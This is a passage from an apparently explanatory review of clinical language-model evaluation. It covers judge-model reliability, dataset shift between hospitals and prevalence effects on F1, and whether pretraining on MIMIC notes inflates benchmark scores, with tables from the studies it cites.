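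A model's HealthBench score depends on how strict the grader is. Inspect Evals replaced OpenAI's grader with GPT-4o-mini and tested models on samples of 250 conversations. OpenAI's o3 scored 0.505, compared with 0.60 in OpenAI's paper, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.205 on the hardest questions, compared with 0.02. The smaller samples may explain some of the difference, but HealthBench scores from different graders are clearly not comparable.

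A judge may also be reliable on only some criteria. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, cite a comparison of five judges in which even the best matched clinicians on only some of eleven criteria. They recommend checking a judge against physicians on each criterion separately, since a judge that can identify complete answers may still miss unsafe ones.

*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) compares the judge with individual physicians. Three senior physicians graded 159 answers. The researchers scored each physician against the other two, and a fourth settled any split. The judge passed if its macro F1 was at least the lower quartile of the physicians' scores, or if its 95% confidence interval included their average. The second condition is too generous, because a smaller study has a wider interval, which makes passing easier.

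### Blind spots shared by judges and physicians

A judge that matches the majority of physicians perfectly can repeat their oversights. Suppose 10 of 100 answers recommend a dangerous combination of drugs, and most physicians overlook the danger in eight of them. A judge that reproduces every majority label passes those eight answers and has 100% agreement, while a judge that catches all ten and otherwise matches the physicians has only 92%. Tuning a judge to match physicians' ratings, as Bokov and colleagues did, can therefore teach it their oversights as well as their expertise.

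The choice of physicians also matters. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, compared judges with two groups of physicians. As a judge, GPT-5.1 had a macro F1 of 0.779 against the first group, in which 80 of 90 were residents, and 0.738 against the second, which had no residents. The groups may differ in other ways, but averaging over mostly junior physicians can hide what senior ones would notice.

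Rubrics have a similar weakness. If no physician wrote a criterion about drug interactions, neither the judge nor the human graders will deduct points for errors about them, and the gap won't lower the agreement between the judge and the graders.

Li and colleagues warn that models from one family tend to have similar gaps in their knowledge, so a GPT judge may pass errors that GPT models regularly make. In their review, 90 of the 134 studies used OpenAI's models as judges. Judge models, like human readers, can also mistake fluent writing for accuracy.

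More ratings from similar physicians would not reveal these problems. Researchers can instead plant errors in answers and count how many the judge finds. In one study that Li and colleagues cite, Claude Opus 4.6's agreement with human annotators had a kappa of 0.78 on ordinary medical concepts, but only 0.24 on concepts the researchers had altered. Zheng and colleagues paired 6,500 correct chains of reasoning with versions containing planted errors, such as a missing safety check or an invented test result. GPT-5.4 was the best of 20 prompted models at telling faulty steps from sound ones, with a macro F1 of 0.754. Planted errors can reveal what both physicians and models overlook, but only for the kinds of error that someone thought to plant.

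## Why do scores change at another hospital, and by how much?

Even a benchmark with perfect labels measures performance only on notes like its own. Dataset shift is a difference between the data used to build or test a model and the data it processes in use. Researchers look for its effects through external validation, or testing a finished model on data from an institution that supplied none of its training data. Some models score almost as well on the new notes, some lose 30 points of F1, and a few score higher than before.

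### Three kinds of shift

Let x be the text a model reads and y the correct label. The joint distribution of texts and labels at a hospital factors in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x) = P(y) × P(x | y)

A new hospital can differ in how often each text occurs (P(x)), how common each label is (P(y)), or the chance that a given text has a given label (P(y | x)).

If only P(x) changes, the notes look different but each text would still get the same label. For example, some epilepsy notes from the University of Michigan lack the heading "History of Present Illness", which software from the University of Pennsylvania relied on to find the relevant passage. The missing heading doesn't change whether the patient has had a seizure.

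A change in P(y) means that a condition or statement becomes more or less common. Epilepsy specialists at Pennsylvania recorded seizure frequency in 36% of their notes, while doctors outside neurology did so in 7%.

If P(y | x) changes, the same words get a different label. The 2010 i2b2 guidelines treat "afebrile" as saying that fever is absent, but three other collections don't count it as a negation, because it has no separate negating word such as "no".

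These changes often occur together. If prevalence falls from 20% to 2% but the content of positive and negative notes stays the same, a note that had a 50% chance of being positive now has a chance of about 8%. A model that still gives it 50% is overconfident.

The type of shift can also depend on how much of the text a model uses. In a maternity note, "difficult extraction" describes a delivery, while "difficult historian" in a Boston discharge note criticises a patient. Either phrase would mean the same thing at the other hospital, so only P(x) has changed for a model that uses the whole sentence, whereas P(y | x) has changed for one that relies mainly on the word "difficult".

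### What differs between hospitals

Some differences come from writing habits. Hospitals have their own templates and abbreviations, and a template can put the same sentence into thousands of notes. For instance, MIMIC-IV discharge summaries include the line "it was a pleasure taking care of you!", which could mislead a model used to detect praise of patients.

Other differences come from the patients and the care they receive. A specialist describes a disease in more detail than a doctor who mentions it in passing, and a city hospital sees different cases from a rural one. If the reference labels are billing codes, they also depend on how thoroughly each hospital codes secondary diagnoses. Annotators at different hospitals may follow different rules.

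All of this changes over time, even within one hospital. In a comparison of emergency notes from two Australian hospitals, several hundred single words helped identify self-harm, but only 20 did so at both hospitals in every year from 2012 to 2017.

### How prevalence alone changes a score

Suppose a model finds 90% of the notes that mention a fall, so its recall is 0.90. It also correctly leaves 95% of the other notes unflagged, a figure called its specificity. A clinic for older patients mentions falls in 20% of its notes, and a general ward in 2%. For 1,000 notes from each, the results are:

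| | Clinic (20%) | Ward (2%) |
|---|---|---|
| Notes that mention a fall | 200 | 20 |
| Falls found | 180 | 18 |
| False alarms | 40 | 49 |
| Precision | 0.82 | 0.27 |
| Recall | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| F1 | 0.86 | 0.41 |
| Accuracy | 0.94 | 0.95 |

F1 falls by half, although the model handles both kinds of note exactly as well as before. The general formula is:

precision = (recall × prevalence) ÷ [recall × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

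The model would need a specificity of 99.6% on the ward to match its precision of 0.82 at the clinic. Accuracy rises slightly on the ward and AUC stays the same, but staff who check flagged notes there find that about three in four flags are wrong, compared with fewer than one in five at the clinic.

The same effect appears in real brain scan reports from Scotland. In *GS-BrainText*, Alex, Grover and colleagues (2026) published labels for 24 findings, such as types of stroke and tumour, in 2,431 reports from five regional health boards. They tested EdIE-R, a system of hand-written rules built on reports from Lothian and refined on reports from Tayside. The numbers of findings and false alarms below are derived from the published scores and label counts.

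| Health board | Reports | Findings per 100 reports | False alarms per 100 reports | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fife | 108 | 99 | 2 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Lothian | 143 | 85 | 5 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Grampian | 521 | 97 | 13 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Greater Glasgow and Clyde | 1,009 | 80 | 16 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Tayside | 650 | 29 | 7 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.86 |

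The developers had used reports from Tayside but not from Fife, yet F1 was lowest in Tayside and highest in Fife. Alex and colleagues attribute the variation to local reporting conventions and differences in the data. Prevalence explains much of Tayside's low score. The system raised fewer false alarms per report there than in Grampian or Glasgow, and its recall was slightly higher. But Tayside's reports contained only about a third as many findings, so false alarms made up a larger share of what the system flagged. If findings had been as common in Tayside as in Grampian, with Tayside's recall and false alarm rate unchanged, its F1 would have been about 0.93, higher than Grampian's or Glasgow's.

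F1 varied slightly more by age than by health board, from 0.78 for patients under 50 to 0.92 for those over 70. Radiologists hedge more when they describe possible strokes in younger patients, with phrases such as "this may possibly be an ischaemic infarct". The same system could therefore score lower at a hospital with younger patients.

All these scores may be too high, because the annotators corrected EdIE-R's output instead of starting from unmarked reports, which probably biased the labels towards the system's answers. In Fife, the system had an F1 of 0.98 against the final labels, while pairs of annotators had an F1 of 0.84 to 0.91 with each other.

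### An early warning from negation

Software that detects negation, as in "no fever", can score well on one kind of text and poorly on another. NegEx, a widely used set of rules, looks for trigger phrases near a medical term. An early evaluation, cited in *Negation detection in Swedish clinical text*, found that NegEx's precision on pathology reports ranged from 19% to 84%, depending on the section.

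By 2014, many specialists considered negation detection solved, because published systems often had F1 scores above 0.90. In *Negation's Not Solved*, Wu, Miller and colleagues (2014) tested this view on four collections of labelled text, comparing a version of NegEx with a machine learning model trained either on text from the same collection as the test data or on the other three collections.

| Test collection | NegEx rules, F1 | Model trained on the other three, F1 | Model trained on the same collection, F1 |
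|---|---|---|---|
| NegEx test set | 0.953 | 0.699 | Not tested |
| 2010 i2b2 notes | 0.821 | 0.839 | 0.936 |
| SHARPn (radiology and breast cancer notes) | 0.623 | 0.790 | 0.935 |
| MiPACQ (notes, medical articles and clinical questions) | 0.713 | 0.691 | 0.736 |

The rules lost 33 points between their own test set and SHARPn. That figure is imprecise because the SHARPn test set has only 48 negated phrases, but the 13-point loss on i2b2 is based on 3,609. Even the model trained on MiPACQ data scored only 0.736 on MiPACQ, so low scores there are mostly due to a hard test.

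More training data from elsewhere did not reliably help. When Wu and colleagues trained on growing portions of the i2b2 notes, performance on SHARPn and MiPACQ stopped improving after about a fifth of the notes. Adding sources could even lower the score. On the NegEx test set, a model trained on i2b2 alone scored 0.954, while one trained on all three other collections scored 0.699. Wu and colleagues concluded that negation detection is easy to optimise for one collection but hard to generalise.

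### The same events in different words

In *Why Do Self-Harm Prediction Models Struggle to Generalise?*, Chen, Conway and colleagues (2026) looked for the causes of one such loss. They studied a model that flags self-harm in triage notes, the short notes emergency department staff write when a patient arrives. Its developers trained it on notes from the Royal Melbourne Hospital, using the weighted frequencies of words and short phrases. Chen and colleagues tested it at Latrobe Regional Health, which serves a mostly rural area in the same Australian state.

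The model's area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all levels of recall, was 0.85 in Melbourne and 0.78 at Latrobe. A random ranking would score roughly the prevalence, here less than 0.02. Prevalence can't explain the fall, because self-harm was slightly more common at Latrobe (1.7% of notes, against 1.4%), which alone would have raised the score a little.

Chen and colleagues compared the hospitals' language by calculating the average weight of each word or phrase at each hospital, then the cosine similarity between the two sets of averages. A value of 1 means the averages are in the same proportions. Similarity was 0.82 for single words, 0.63 for two-word phrases and 0.47 for three-word phrases, so the hospitals used many of the same words but combined them differently.

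They also listed the words most useful for identifying self-harm. Melbourne's list had 472 single words and Latrobe's had 365, with 213 on both, including "overdose" and "suicidal". Phrases such as "recent relationship breakdown" appeared only on Melbourne's lists. Latrobe's included "with police" and "section 351", which police use to detain people under mental health law. Melbourne has an emergency mental health team and Latrobe doesn't, which may be why Melbourne's notes give more of the social background.

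The self-harm notes described similar events at both hospitals. When Chen and colleagues grouped the notes by topic, every topic at Latrobe had a close match in Melbourne, and most concerned overdoses. This suggests that the model depended partly on local wording. But the researchers did not test whether removing any of these differences would restore the score, and they note that annotation practices may also have differed. Melbourne's lists may be longer partly because it supplied more than twice as many notes, which makes weak associations easier to detect.

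### Specialty can matter as much as the hospital

Xie, Terman and colleagues (2023) tested changes of specialty and hospital separately in *Generalization of finetuned transformer language models to new clinical contexts*. They fine-tuned BERT, a small language model that Google released in 2018, on 700 notes by epilepsy specialists at the University of Pennsylvania. One task was to decide from a note whether the patient was free of seizures, still having them, or impossible to classify.

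Agreement with the labels fell by 0.17 on notes by Pennsylvania neurologists who were not epilepsy specialists, and by a further 0.12 on notes by doctors outside neurology. It fell by 0.12 on notes by epilepsy specialists at Michigan. Changing specialty within an institution therefore reduced agreement at least as much as changing institution within a specialty, though each new test set had only 100 notes.

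Human readers had less trouble. Kappa between annotators was 0.82 for both groups of neurologists and 0.74 for the other doctors. But the share of unclassifiable notes rose from 8% among specialists to 35% outside neurology. Missing text may explain some of the loss at Michigan. The software passed the model only a short extract from each note, and 15% of the Michigan extracts lacked some of the relevant information.

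The model also had to quote the phrase that gave the patient's seizure frequency. F1 was 0.12 higher on notes from outside neurology than on specialists' notes, although the model was worse at quoting answers from them. The score rose because more of these notes contained no answer, and the model recognised missing answers equally well in both groups.

A model's overall score can rise even when it does worse on notes that contain an answer. Suppose F1 on those notes is 0.70 for specialists' notes and 0.59 for notes from outside neurology, while F1 on notes without an answer is 0.95 in both settings. Specialists give a frequency in 36% of notes, so the overall score is 0.36 × 0.70 + 0.64 × 0.95 = 0.86. Outside neurology, 7% of notes give one, so the overall score is 0.07 × 0.59 + 0.93 × 0.95 = 0.92.

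Scores fell further in a study where both the specialty and the hospital changed. In *Fine-Tune, Don't Prompt, Your Language Model to Identify Biased Language*, Landi, Alleva and colleagues (2026) used excerpts from maternity notes at Mount Sinai in New York to train models to classify words about patients as stigmatising, privileging (positive about the patient) or neutral. The best model on those notes was GatorTron, a clinical language model, with an F1 of 0.96. Its F1 was 0.66 on MIMIC-IV discharge notes from Boston.

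Fitting the model to Mount Sinai doesn't explain all of that 30-point fall, because the Boston test was evidently harder. A general model, Llama 3.3, received the same kind of excerpts with no labelled examples from either hospital, and its F1 still fell from 0.78 at Mount Sinai to 0.60 in Boston.

The difference in sampling may be one reason. Landi and colleagues drew the Mount Sinai excerpts at random from all those containing a listed word, so common words dominated. For Boston they took five excerpts for each of 55 words, which gave rare words as much weight as common ones.

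In the opposite direction, a model trained on the Boston excerpts scored 0.80 there and 0.71 at Mount Sinai. Landi and colleagues infer that training on varied specialties helps more than training on several institutions would. That is plausible, but their design can't separate the two effects. The Boston model's score also fell less partly because it started lower, and 0.71 is still far below the 0.96 scored by the model trained at Mount Sinai.

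Scores can drop less when the first hospital supplies a lot of text. In *Multi-domain Clinical Natural Language Processing with MedCAT*, Kraljevic, Searle and colleagues (2020) moved a concept extraction tool between three London hospital organisations. They had trained it first on about 17 million documents from King's College Hospital, then on clinicians' annotations. The scores below are averages over groups of conditions such as diabetes and heart failure.

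| Test site | F1 before local training | F1 after local training |
|---|---|---|
| King's College Hospital | – | 0.947 |
| University College London Hospitals | 0.903 | 0.926 |
| South London and Maudsley (mental health) | 0.885 | 0.945 |

The tool lost four to six points, and local training recovered about half the loss at University College and nearly all of it at the Maudsley. Differences between the test sets affect these figures. University College's notes were all from patients with confirmed or suspected Covid-19. The Maudsley team discarded annotations on which its two annotators disagreed, which probably made its test easier, while King's had no double annotation.

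### Do large general models lose less?

Large language models are pretrained on many styles of writing, so local wording might affect them less. The clearest support comes from *Toward Federated Large Language Models in Medicine* (Li, Chen and colleagues, January 2026). The study compared ordinary training on pooled notes with federated learning, in which hospitals train a shared model by exchanging parameter updates instead of patients' notes. The pooled versions allow a direct comparison between BERT and a large language model, both trained on MIMIC-III and MTSamples (a collection of sample medical reports) to mark problems, treatments, tests and drugs.

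| Test notes | BERT, F1 | Large language model, F1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III (used in training) | 0.807 | 0.865 | 0.058 |
| MTSamples (used in training) | 0.827 | 0.870 | 0.043 |
| UT Physicians (new) | 0.692 | 0.852 | 0.160 |
| i2b2 (new) | 0.768 | 0.863 | 0.095 |

On the new notes, BERT lost between 4 and 14 points, while the large model lost less than 2. The i2b2 notes are only partly external, because some come from Beth Israel Deaconess, the hospital that supplied MIMIC's data. That may be why BERT lost less on them. The UT Physicians notes are a better test of performance at another hospital, and the large model's lead was widest there.

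The large model had also been fine-tuned on labelled notes, so size alone did not produce this result. Without fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 scored only 0.256 on the UT Physicians notes. Some of its errors were probably in where phrases start and end, which a model can't determine without access to the annotators' conventions. GPT-4o, also without fine-tuning, scored 0.602 on MTSamples with strict matching and 0.834 with lenient matching.

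Fine-tuned large models can still score much lower at another hospital. Li and colleagues annotated 291 sentences from four patients at Yale New Haven Health to imitate a hospital with few labels. Their best federated model scored 0.730 on these sentences, compared with 0.80 to 0.90 on test notes from the three sources used to train it, though four patients are too few for a precise estimate. Li and colleagues also cite a fine-tuned model for predicting hospital admissions that lost more than 20% of its accuracy on patients from elsewhere.

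The Pennsylvania epilepsy notes provide a second comparison. *Zero-Shot Extraction of Seizure Outcomes from Clinical Notes Using Generative Pretrained Transformers* (Ojemann, Xie and colleagues, 2025) compares two models on the seizure question: Llama 2, a general model from 2023 used without fine-tuning, and a clinical version of BERT fine-tuned on the specialists' notes.

| Who wrote the notes | Fine-tuned BERT, accuracy | Llama 2, accuracy |
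|---|---|---|
| Epilepsy specialists | 84% | about 75% |
| Other neurologists | 67% | 76% |
| Doctors outside neurology | 52% | 49% |

Llama 2 scored no lower on the second group of neurologists' notes than on the first, and it overtook BERT on the second. It had not been trained on the specialists' notes, so it had no advantage on them to begin with. But on notes from outside neurology, both models were right only about half the time. Current models are far stronger than Llama 2 and might do better on those notes.

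Some recent studies found little or no loss. *Improving Drug Identification in Overdose Death Surveillance using Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a small fine-tuned model, Qwen-3 1.7B, had an F1 of 0.984 on its original test set and 0.968 on an external one. On the external set, a version of BERT pretrained on clinical text scored 0.966, while standard BERT scored only 0.723. A small model can therefore transfer well too, at least for recognising drugs, whose names presumably vary less between sites than descriptions of symptoms do.

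*Instruction-Tuning Large Language Models with Medical Classification Data Improves ICD Coding* (2025) even found higher scores at a second institution. Its eight models were fine-tuned on entries from medical coding catalogues to assign codes to German tumour diagnoses. The best model gave exactly the right code for 86% of the external diagnoses. The paper warns against reading the higher scores as better general performance, since the external set was small and covered a narrow clinical area.

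In *Uncertainty-Aware Large Language Models for Explainable Disease Diagnosis* (2025), accuracy at a second site was 0.16 to 0.19 higher for fine-tuned models than for the same models without fine-tuning. The benefit of fine-tuning carried over to the second site, but this comparison doesn't measure how much accuracy each model lost between sites.

Scores seem to drop less for fine-tuned large models than for BERT when they extract information from unfamiliar notes. The evidence is limited, because few studies test both kinds of model on the same external data, and the size of the drop depends heavily on the task.

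### A new dataset from the same hospital

MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV both come from Beth Israel Deaconess, so testing a MIMIC-III model on MIMIC-IV is not external validation. The datasets also overlap in time, and some patients are in both. *Interpretable machine learning for postoperative sepsis prediction in ICU patients* gives the periods as 2001 to 2012 for MIMIC-III and 2008 to 2019 for MIMIC-IV.

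In *Clinical temporal relation extraction with long-context transformers*, Polisetty and Godavarthi (2026) used MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV to study what they call robustness to dataset shift. Their models predicted which of two events in a discharge summary came first. On MIMIC-III, the best model trained on MIMIC-IV had a macro F1 of 0.924, compared with 0.939 for the best model trained on MIMIC-III.

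A loss of 1.5 points is reassuring about changes between two datasets from one hospital, but it is weak evidence of performance at another. The same automatic rules also labelled both datasets, so the loss doesn't reflect any difference in labelling method. A physician review confirmed only 160 of 200 labels, so a model could gain points on either dataset by repeating the rules' mistakes.

Researchers can at least avoid testing a model on patients from its training data. PhysioNet's CareVue subset of MIMIC-III, named after an older record system, excludes everyone in MIMIC-IV. *OmniTFT*, which forecasts patients' measurements in intensive care, uses the subset as a "temporal" external test and adds a separate database from many hospitals. *Developing and validating a machine learning pharmaceutical therapy recommender system* uses it alongside data from a Chicago hospital group. Both developed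 their models on MIMIC-IV, so the CareVue subset tests them on earlier patients, whereas a hospital needs a model that works on future ones.

### When the annotation rules change

A model can also score lower at a new hospital because the annotators there follow different rules. Suppose a model has learned from the i2b2 notes to mark "her shortness of breath", as the i2b2 guidelines require, while annotators at the new hospital leave out "her". Under strict matching, each such phrase counts as both a false positive and a miss. If this affects 10 of 100 phrases and the model's output otherwise matches the annotations, its F1 is 0.90.

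Counts from real data give a rough estimate of how much the "afebrile" rule affects scores. Wu and colleagues found that 299 of the 3,609 negated phrases in i2b2 (8.3%) are single terms that contain their own negation, such as "afebrile" or "NAD" for "no acute distress". A model that followed the other collections' rule and ignored all of these terms, but made no other mistakes, would have a recall of 0.917 and an F1 of 0.957, about 4 points below a perfect score. On the i2b2 notes, the model trained on the other collections scored about 10 points lower than the one trained on i2b2 itself, so most of that gap must have other causes.

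Annotating both sites under the same rules removes much of this uncertainty. Landi and colleagues had the same three clinicians label the New York and Boston excerpts, but measured agreement only on the New York ones. Xie and colleagues used one protocol for all the Pennsylvania notes, but at Michigan a researcher judged the model's answers instead of labelling the notes beforehand. Agreement on quoted seizure frequencies and dates was 0.89 and 0.87 at Michigan, nearly the same as the 0.90 and 0.88 at Pennsylvania. However, a reviewer who has already seen an answer may be more willing to accept it.

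Different annotation rules also make gains from local training harder to interpret. When a model improves after training on a new hospital's labels, as MedCAT did in London, some or all of the gain may come from learning the local annotators' conventions rather than from getting better at reading the language of the local notes.

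## Does pretraining on the notes behind a benchmark inflate its scores?

A model can also adapt to one hospital before it receives any labels. Most developers of clinical language models pretrain them on hospital notes from MIMIC, which is also the source of MedNLI, RadQA and CLIP. Harrigian, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *An Eye on Clinical BERT*, point out that researchers often test clinical models on datasets drawn from the same public notes used to pretrain them. A high score may then mean that a model works well on clinical text in general, or only on notes from Beth Israel Deaconess, the hospital where MIMIC's notes were collected.

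Several of the best-known models were pretrained on the notes behind benchmarks. *Clinical Outcome Prediction from Admission Notes using Self-Supervised Knowledge Integration* (van Aken, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2021) describes two BERT models from 2019. Huang and colleagues pretrained ClinicalBERT on 100,000 random MIMIC-III notes, and Alsentzer and colleagues pretrained a similar model on every MIMIC-III discharge summary. The Clinical-T5 models in *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* were pretrained on about 1.2 billion words from MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV. That is little text for pretraining, so the developers went through it more than 15 times.

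### Three reasons for a higher score

Pretraining on MIMIC can raise a score on a MIMIC benchmark in three ways. The model learns clinical language that many hospitals share, such as "s/p CABG" for a patient who has had bypass surgery. It learns one hospital's style, including its templates, headings and local abbreviations. It also sees the exact wording of the test notes before it is tested on them.

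Of what a model learns by pretraining on MIMIC notes, only the clinical language that hospitals share is likely to help at another hospital. Familiarity with the test notes doesn't help outside the test. Some of what the model learns about MIMIC's style is useless even at the Boston hospital where the notes were written, because the marks that replace names and dates exist only in the research copy.

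Whether a gain from learning a hospital's style counts as inflation depends on what the score is for. If a hospital pretrains a model on its own notes and will use it on its own patients, it helps for the model to know the hospital's style, and a test on those notes is fair as long as the hospital kept the test patients out of pretraining. The same score would mislead another hospital considering the model.

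### The text without the labels

Pretraining on the notes behind a benchmark is mostly text contamination, in which the model is trained on the test's inputs but not its answers. Predicting missing words in the notes doesn't reveal which sentences CLIP's doctors marked as follow-up items. MedNLI's hypotheses aren't in the notes. RadQA's answers are phrases from the notes, so the model is trained on those phrases but not on the questions.

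Pretraining on the notes could still help a model. Suppose a MedNLI premise is only "EF 20%", meaning that the heart pumps out a fifth of its blood with each beat, and the hypothesis is that the patient has heart failure. A model pretrained on the whole note many times may have learned to associate that figure with the words "severe heart failure" two lines later, which aren't in the test.

The same memory could also lower a model's score. In the earlier MedNLI example, a premise about mild heart failure neither entails nor contradicts a cough. If the full note mentions a cough and the model has memorized this detail, the model may wrongly choose "entails".

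Some evidence suggests that pretraining on the notes helps little without labels. *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* (2026) introduces Lang1, a family of models from New York University pretrained on 80 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from clinical notes and 627 billion from the web. Accuracy on reading comprehension rose during pretraining, but the models stayed close to chance on clinical prediction tasks until the researchers fine-tuned them.

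GatorTron scored 30 points lower on the Boston excerpts than on the New York maternity notes, although Landi and colleagues note that its developers had included MIMIC notes in its pretraining. This exposure may have prevented a larger drop, but it didn't replace labelled examples from Boston.

### When the notes contain the answer

The risk is greater if a benchmark's answers appear later in the same note as the text given to the model. Van Aken and colleagues built such a test from MIMIC-III discharge summaries. They kept only the sections known on admission, such as the main complaint, medical history and physical examination. Models had to use these sections to predict the patient's diagnoses at discharge, procedures, length of stay and whether the patient would die in hospital.

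Pretraining on complete discharge summaries exposes a model to the sections left out of the benchmark's inputs. Those sections often state the outcome, so this is close to label contamination. Van Aken and colleagues flagged the results of Alsentzer's model, which they call DischargeBERT, because its pretraining data included all the test data. Its developers started from BioBERT, which was pretrained on journal articles, so comparing the two models shows what the discharge summaries added.

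| Prediction | BioBERT, AUC (%) | DischargeBERT, AUC (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses | 82.81 | 82.86 | 0.05 |
| Procedures | 86.36 | 87.09 | 0.73 |
| Death in hospital | 82.55 | 84.51 | 1.96 |
| Length of stay | 71.59 | 71.73 | 0.14 |

Van Aken and colleagues think exposure to the test data probably explains DischargeBERT's high score on predicting deaths. That is plausible, since a death is a distinctive fact for a model to memorize. But discharge summaries state diagnoses just as explicitly, and DischargeBERT gained almost nothing on predicting those.

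Their own model, CORe, shows that part of the gain was possible without any exposure. They built it by training BioBERT to judge whether a passage about admission and a passage about the outcome belonged together. One version, which learned from patients' notes using only MIMIC-III summaries from the training set, scored 83.60 on predicting deaths. Another, which learned only from medical articles and case reports, scored 83.64. Both gained about one point over BioBERT, roughly half of DischargeBERT's gain.

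### The dispute over clinical pretraining

*Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* made a strong early case for pretraining on notes. It compared T5 models of the same design, pretrained on either general text or MIMIC, after fine-tuning them on the same three benchmarks.

| Model | Parameters | MedNLI, accuracy | RadQA, F1 | CLIP, micro F1 | CLIP, macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Base | 220 million | 0.818 | 0.662 | 0.767 | 0.594 |
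| T5-Base, then MIMIC | 220 million | 0.852 | 0.689 | 0.772 | 0.605 |
| Clinical-T5-Base (MIMIC only) | 220 million | 0.855 | 0.710 | 0.793 | 0.652 |
| T5-Large | 770 million | 0.849 | 0.700 | 0.779 | 0.629 |
| Clinical-T5-Large (MIMIC only) | 770 million | 0.872 | 0.745 | 0.800 | 0.663 |
| T5-XL | 3 billion | 0.869 | 0.729 | 0.780 | 0.640 |

The models pretrained only on MIMIC beat general models of the same size by two to six points. Clinical-T5-Large scored slightly higher on every measure except exact matches in RadQA than T5-XL, which is about four times as large. For a hospital with limited computing power, that would be a good reason to choose a clinical model.

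The two clinical versions of T5-Base also differ in how much MIMIC text they processed. The version that started from general T5 trained on about 13 billion tokens of notes, and the one trained from scratch on about 40 billion. MIMIC has only about 2 billion tokens, so the first version made six or seven passes through it and the second about 20. The second gained more on every measure. Memorizing the notes would produce this pattern, but so would learning more about clinical language. The researchers also suspect that they chose a poor learning rate (the size of each training adjustment) for the first version.

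All three benchmarks come from MIMIC, so these results can't show how much of the gain would carry over to another hospital. Li, Harrigian and colleagues (2024) took up this question in *Are Clinical T5 Models Better for Clinical Text?* They compared five T5 models, including the clinical model from the earlier work, which they call MIMIC-T5, and FLAN-T5, a general version that Google had trained further on many tasks with written instructions. To check whether the earlier results had depended on one lucky split, they merged each benchmark's training and development sets, divided them into five parts and repeated the training with a different part held out each time.

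| Benchmark | MIMIC-T5 | FLAN-T5 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedNLI, accuracy | 86.8 | 86.0 | 0.8 |
| RadQA, F1 | 73.4 | 70.6 | 2.8 |
| CLIP, F1 | 79.3 | 79.4 | −0.1 |

Only the difference on RadQA was statistically significant. MIMIC-T5 significantly outscored the original T5 on all three benchmarks, which confirms the earlier finding. But FLAN-T5 had gained most of the same benefit from training on ordinary tasks, so the original T5 was a weak baseline.

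A model pretrained first on journal articles and then on MIMIC did not significantly outscore the general models on any of the three benchmarks. If exposure to the test notes were enough to raise scores much, this model should have benefited too, unless it had processed the notes too few times to retain them.

Li and colleagues suggest that MIMIC-T5's remaining advantage could come from overfitting to the corpus behind the benchmarks. They also found that the clinical T5 models performed worse when tested on different clinical domains. One would expect this if much of the advantage came from MIMIC's style or from the test notes, but it is hard to explain if the models had mainly learned language that all hospitals share.

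### The eye clinic

Harrigian and colleagues used a dataset that avoids this circularity entirely, drawn from notes on eye clinic visits at Johns Hopkins in Baltimore between 2013 and 2022. An ophthalmology resident and an optometrist labelled phrases from 736 visits by 348 patients, recording details such as which eye was affected and whether the disease was active. Even simple terms depended on context. In a sample note, the software that proposed phrases for labelling flagged "MI" as a heart attack when it meant Michigan, where the patient was going on holiday.

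The researchers fine-tuned ordinary BERT and Clinical BERT, Alsentzer's model pretrained on intensive care notes, on 14 classification tasks. They then repeated this after pretraining both models further on eye clinic notes. These notes came only from patients outside the labelled set, so neither model was pretrained on the test patients' notes.

| Pretraining | BERT, macro F1 | Clinical BERT, macro F1 |
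|---|---|---|
| As released | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| With further pretraining on eye clinic notes | 0.82 | 0.82 |

Pretraining on intensive care notes made no significant difference, while pretraining on local notes added seven or eight points. A third model, pretrained only on the eye clinic notes and with its own vocabulary, reached 0.81. So pretraining on local text can improve scores a good deal even when that text includes none of the test notes. MIMIC-pretrained models presumably get some of this benefit when researchers test them on MIMIC.

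The difference of seven or eight points combines the effects of knowing the language of eye medicine and knowing one hospital's habits, which this experiment can't separate. Eye care notes are also about as different from intensive care notes as clinical notes get, so Clinical BERT might have had an advantage on general medical notes from the same hospital.

### Evidence that the gains carry over

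Other results are more favourable to clinical pretraining. In a 2021 comparison, models pretrained at different institutions and in different care settings did about equally well on new tasks, with no significant differences. This suggests that a hospital can use a clinical model from elsewhere without repeating the pretraining. That seems to conflict with the eye clinic results, unless notes from different general wards resemble each other much more than they resemble eye clinic notes.

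Van Aken and colleagues tested transfer by applying models fine-tuned on MIMIC-III, without further training, to 1,118 notes from a 2014 i2b2 task. The version of CORe pretrained on patients' notes reached an AUC of 82.3%, the version pretrained on articles 81.5%, and BioBERT 80.4%. These figures are close to the models' scores on MIMIC, and van Aken and colleagues conclude that the models generalise to other hospitals.

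That conclusion is reasonable for the models as a whole, but it is less informative about clinical pretraining. BioBERT transferred nearly as well without pretraining on hospital notes, so most of the ability must have come from fine-tuning. CORe's pretraining data also included 4,777 notes from earlier i2b2 tasks, which may have made the 2014 notes more familiar. The i2b2 test covered only five diagnosis codes, compared with 1,266 on MIMIC, so similar scores don't mean the two tests were equally hard.

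In *Using Natural Language Processing to Identify Adverse Drug Events*, Katz, Dhankar and colleagues (2026) compared BioBERT with BlueBERT, whose pretraining included MIMIC-III notes. They fine-tuned both models on primary care notes from Manitoba, Canada, to decide whether a note described harm from a drug, mark the drugs and symptoms, and link each drug to the symptoms it had caused. For the first task, they also tried notes that another language model had rewritten under standard headings, with abbreviations spelled out.

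| Task | BioBERT, F1 | BlueBERT, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding notes that describe harm, original wording | 0.598 | 0.644 |
| Finding notes that describe harm, rewritten notes | 0.695 | 0.675 |
| Marking drugs and symptoms, strict matching | 0.212 | 0.500 |
| Linking drugs to symptoms | 0.573 | 0.483 |

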